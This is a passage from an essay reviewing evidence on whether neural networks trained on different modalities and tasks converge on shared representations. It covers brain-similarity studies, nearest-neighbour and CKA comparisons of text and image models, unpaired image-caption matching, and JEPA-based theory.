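A rival view is that models resemble the brain because they learn generally useful features, and that the training task matters little. Huh and colleagues cite Antonello and Huth for this view. Chen and Bonner (2025) provide evidence for it from vision in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They analysed sets of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, only in their architecture, or only in their training task. They measured how well the other networks and human brain activity could each predict every principal component of a network's activity.

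Most components were specific to one network and had little counterpart in the brain. The few that nearly all networks shared were also the ones brain activity predicted best. Across the nine networks trained on different tasks, the correlation between how widely a component was shared and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.68. It fell to 0.32 after controlling for how much of the network's activity each component accounted for, so part of the relation comes from large components being easier to find in both other networks and the brain. Chen and Bonner found few components that matched the brain well but appeared only in networks with a certain architecture or task.

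They then reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared components. Similarity to the visual cortex hardly changed, rising slightly on average. Untrained networks also shared components, because they all received the same images, but those components matched the brain much less well. The features that make a network resemble the visual cortex are therefore learned, though very different training tasks can produce them.

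Mahner and colleagues found much the same with a different method. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (r = 0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). They also examined nine models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had trained further to match human similarity judgements, and found that this training had raised universality in eight.

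These results are consistent with the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which predicts that networks will share the features many tasks need. But they challenge the idea that a network has to train on many tasks to learn those features. How seriously they challenge it depends on how one counts tasks. Chen and Bonner's nine networks included several trained with contrastive learning, which Huh and colleagues regard as many tasks at once, and even object classification requires distinguishing many categories. The Taskonomy networks, many of which had much narrower tasks, shared far less with other models.

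Human choices may also explain some of the agreement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people. Mahner and colleagues note that their models mostly suit tasks that people find useful. Models that nobody finds useful are less likely to be released, so surveys may overstate how often training leads to representations like the brain's.

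## Surveys: do text-only and image-only models agree?

Text-only and image-only models agree far more often than chance on which things are similar. They agree much less than two models of the same modality do, and they agree most on broad categories. This evidence about convergence between networks avoids a weakness of the surveys of vision models, in which every network received the same images. However, none of the comparisons directly varied the number of training tasks.

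### Comparing models that share no inputs

Huh and colleagues gave image models a set of images and text models the captions. Each image-caption pair then has a row in both models' kernels, so the usual similarity scores work. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and computed the neighbour score with k = 10, taking the score from the best-matching pair of layers.

The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. The relation was roughly linear. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the best pairs shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences.

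CLIP's image network scored highest, but its scores fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. This is the original result most relevant to narrow training, because the network became less like the text models when it specialised in one task. But the new task also replaced the caption matching that had tied CLIP to language, which could also explain the drop. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of CLIP further on the same photographs without captions, giving some copies one kind of label and others several.

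### Why two views of one world might give the same kernel

Phillip Isola told Quanta Magazine that the two kinds of model agree "because they're both shadows of the same world". Huh and colleagues make this precise for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. Each modality records every event in its own way, and no two events produce the same record. A contrastive learner receives pairs of records and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Its best solution satisfies

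f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant,

where P(a, b) is the chance that a nearby pair consists of a and b. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive when two events occur together more often than chance predicts.

For example, suppose 10% of events are boats, 20% are open water, and 8% of nearby pairs are a boat and water. The logarithm is log(0.08/(0.1 × 0.2)), or 1.39. Photographs and captions represent the same events differently, so the probabilities, and therefore the kernels, are the same in both. Centring removes the constant, which makes the CKA between the two learners exactly 1.

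The argument fails if a modality loses information. Suppose 10% of events are cars, 1% of nearby pairs are a car and water, and the captions call both boats and cars "vehicles". The image learner gets a value of 1.39 for boats with water and log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69 for cars with water. The text learner gets a single value for both, log(0.09/0.04) = 0.81.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech and a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse. They suggest that the information two modalities share limits how similar their representations can be. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten very detailed captions to various lengths, and found that representations of the longer versions were more similar to those of the image models.

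"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the idea on colours. It counts how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and uses these counts to arrange the colours in space. This arrangement roughly matches both the arrangement of colour words in language models and the way people perceive colours. However, the test involves only a few colours, and text and images both describe colour well.

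### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues argue that 1,024 images are too few to test fine detail. A set that small may contain only a few cars, so a photograph of a car has the same nearest neighbours in both models. In a much larger set, its nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car in the same pose, while in the text model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match.

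The test kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries and searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images. The image model was DINOv2, which learned from photographs without captions, and the text model was OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 images | Score with 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1% | About 0.135 | Stable |

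Scores for same-modality pairs fell far less. With up to a million images, the nearest-neighbour score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which were trained by different methods, also remained much more similar to each other than the text-image pairs did. A larger set therefore doesn't necessarily lower the score when two models agree on detail.

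A simple case produces the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into 20 equal categories. Two models place each photograph nearest to the other 49 in its category, but their arrangements within a category are unrelated. The expected score for ten neighbours is 10/49, or about 0.20. With a million photographs, each category has 50,000 and the score for ten neighbours falls to 0.0002. If the number of neighbours grows to 10,000, again 1% of the set, the score returns to 0.20.

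The real score fell much more slowly than this. The set grew almost 15,000-fold, while the ten-neighbour score fell only 17-fold. It is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the models must agree on more than a fixed list of broad categories. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and a score of 1% is very far from that. They also found that most of the remaining matches they examined in the larger sets were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of one photograph.

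Poor captions don't explain the decline. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, scores were higher overall but still fell as the set grew. The decline also appeared with other text and image models, and in comparisons of text with video or sound.

The theory and the original test also assume one caption per image, but an image can have many possible captions. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption, the standard scores fell. They treat this as a limitation of the score rather than evidence that the models disagree.

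### Shared neighbourhoods or shared categories?

Gröger and colleagues reanalysed the original comparison with 204 pairs of models, using shuffled captions to correct for the effects of width and depth. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances.

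Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not vice versa.

Koepke and colleagues interpret the same result differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, the proportion at which their own scores stayed stable in sets of up to 15 million. On this reading, a neighbourhood that covers 1% of all images isn't very local, so the "local" similarity that survives the correction is agreement on broad categories.

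Short captions partly explain why a global score such as CKA didn't also detect the agreement. When Koepke and colleagues used detailed captions for the Wikipedia images, corrected CKA between text and image models rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew longer. So Gröger and colleagues' correction mainly removed the *trend* in CKA on short captions, and it doesn't show that text and image models have no global similarity.

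CKA can also be high when models share only coarse structure, because it gives most weight to the few directions in which activity varies most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions of a text model and an image model, the rank correlation between the two models' distances between ImageNet photographs was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55, but hardly changed the correlation for pairs of the same modality. So the weaker directions contain structure that is consistent within each modality but not shared between them.

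They also expressed text-image similarity on ImageNet as a percentage of the similarity between image models.

| What they compared | Percentage of image-image similarity |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| Ranking of distances between all photographs | 51–58% |
| Ranking of distances within each category | 77–85% |

Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement, so missing detail in the text can't account for the whole gap. If text and image models agreed only on categories, the percentage within a category (last row) should be close to zero, but it isn't. This suggests that their agreement is mostly coarse and weakens with detail, but extends below the category level.

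### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend predicts how similar newer language models are to DINOv2. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and extended it to models that beat that study's strongest, Llama-3-70B, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than their average did, and similarity seemed to level off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

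In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models, old and new, with DINOv3 and found that the captions matter here too. On long, careful captions written by people, the language models' similarity to DINOv3 correlated with their general knowledge at 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length doesn't fully explain the difference.

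The two studies don't contradict each other, because a correlation across old and new models can be positive even if similarity rises more slowly among the newest ones. Similarity correlated strongly with performance on school science questions (0.73) but not significantly with performance on mathematical word problems.

Herbst and colleagues also provide better reference points for the original 0.16. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. With good captions, text models designed to produce one vector per passage scored above 0.3 with DINOv2 and DINOv3, higher than CLIP's own text and image networks scored with each other. CLIP had learned from matching pairs, but its training rewards it for finding the right caption, not for giving images and captions the same neighbours, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. All these scores also come from sets of 1,024, so if Koepke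 and colleagues are right, they mainly measure coarse agreement.

### Matching images and text without pairs

If text and image models arrange their representations similarly enough, it should be possible to match captions to images from the two arrangements alone. Huh and colleagues suggested this as a consequence of their hypothesis. For text models, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presented a method that translates one model's vectors into another's without paired examples.

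Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, extended the idea to images and text. Isola is a co-author, which makes this October 2026 paper the nearest thing to a reply from the original team. The method starts with one set of images and a separate set of captions, none of which belong together:

1. Sort the image vectors into 30 clusters, and do the same with the caption vectors.
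2. Match the image clusters to the text clusters in whichever way gives the highest CKA between their centres. Repeat with 30 random samples and combine the results.
3. Use the matched clusters to guess which caption goes with each image, and find the rotation that best brings the guessed pairs together.
4. Guess the pairs again after the rotation, and repeat.

Schnaus and colleagues then tested the rotation on true pairs. They measured the fraction of captions that lie closer to an image than its own caption does, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for guessing. The average over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, so about 154 captions in a set of 1,000 would rank above the right one. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, the figure is 0.0006, or less than one in 1,000.

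The rotation also allowed photographs to be classified by comparing them with category names. Average accuracy on ten categories was 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The average error rose to 0.236 when the images and captions came from different collections, but the method still worked, so it does more than recover hidden pairs within one dataset.

This result strengthens the case for convergence in one respect. Although the agreement is coarse, the clusters must form a pattern distinctive enough to show which image cluster corresponds to which text cluster. Across several scientific fields, CKA between two models explained 69% of the variation in how well the method worked, so similarity scores measure something useful.

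But it doesn't settle the argument about detail. Schnaus and colleagues accept, citing Koepke and colleagues, that the match is mostly coarse. When they applied the same method to pairs of text models, the error was zero to four decimal places. The two camps now disagree less about the measurements than about whether coarse agreement is a step towards a common representation. Koepke and colleagues compare text and image models to animals whose different senses give them overlapping but distinct worlds.

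### The kind of task and the number of tasks

The original trend comes from comparing language models that were all trained to predict text. The better models have probably learned more of the small tasks involved in predicting text, but they also tend to be larger and trained on more data, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. The theoretical argument doesn't isolate it either. In its idealised world, a single contrastive objective is enough for convergence, unless one counts that objective as many tasks.

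Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, come closest to a controlled test, because they varied the kind of task while keeping the texts and the network the same. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two inputs treated as views of the same thing, while keeping vectors spread out overall. Balestriero and LeCun prove that an image network and a text network trained separately in this way learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their views connect the same states of the world with the same probabilities. The proof assumes an idealised finite world and a training objective with only one best solution, up to a rotation.

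Two people's descriptions of the same scene are good views for text because they share the scene but not the wording. Two fragments of one description also share its wording, so the network can match them by style. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction has a similar form, where the two views are the start of a text and its continuation.

They trained networks on texts about 940 million web images and compared them with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test.

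| Text model | Weights | Training task | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | Match different texts about one image | 0.184 |
| Same network | 109 million | Predict the next word | 0.111 |
| Same network | 109 million | Match two altered copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Predict the next word, on far more text | 0.154 |

Only the first network had information about which texts describe the same image. In a smaller experiment, however, giving a next-word model two captions of the same image at a time raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043, while a JEPA that matched captions reached 0.062. Most of the web texts came from a captioning system that processes images through CLIP, which may have raised all three small networks' scores but doesn't explain the differences between them. The first network's score also varied, and a fourth run with a different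 setting scored only 0.121.

The JEPA probably has an advantage because it discards wording. Balestriero and LeCun estimated how much of each text representation depends on the scene rather than on the particular caption. In the smaller experiment, the share was 0.80 for the network that matched captions and 0.61 for next-word prediction. They prove that the part of a text representation that depends on wording limits how well any rotation can match the representation to an image network's.

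This complicates the inference that training on more tasks makes models more similar across modalities. Predicting an author's exact words rules out many text representations, but the remaining ones must keep information that no photograph contains. The same may be true of solving mathematical word problems. Adding tasks could therefore make text models more alike but *less* like image models, unless the tasks concern things that both text and images record.

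Researchers could test this with artificial scenes whose latent variables are known, giving each scene an image and a written description. They would train text networks on one, two, four or eight questions about each scene, and image networks of fixed size on different questions. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem suggests that both kinds of network should recover the same variables once each set of questions covers them. A second version would add questions about wording for the text networks and about lighting for the image networks, to test whether the two kinds become less similar even as the number of tasks rises.
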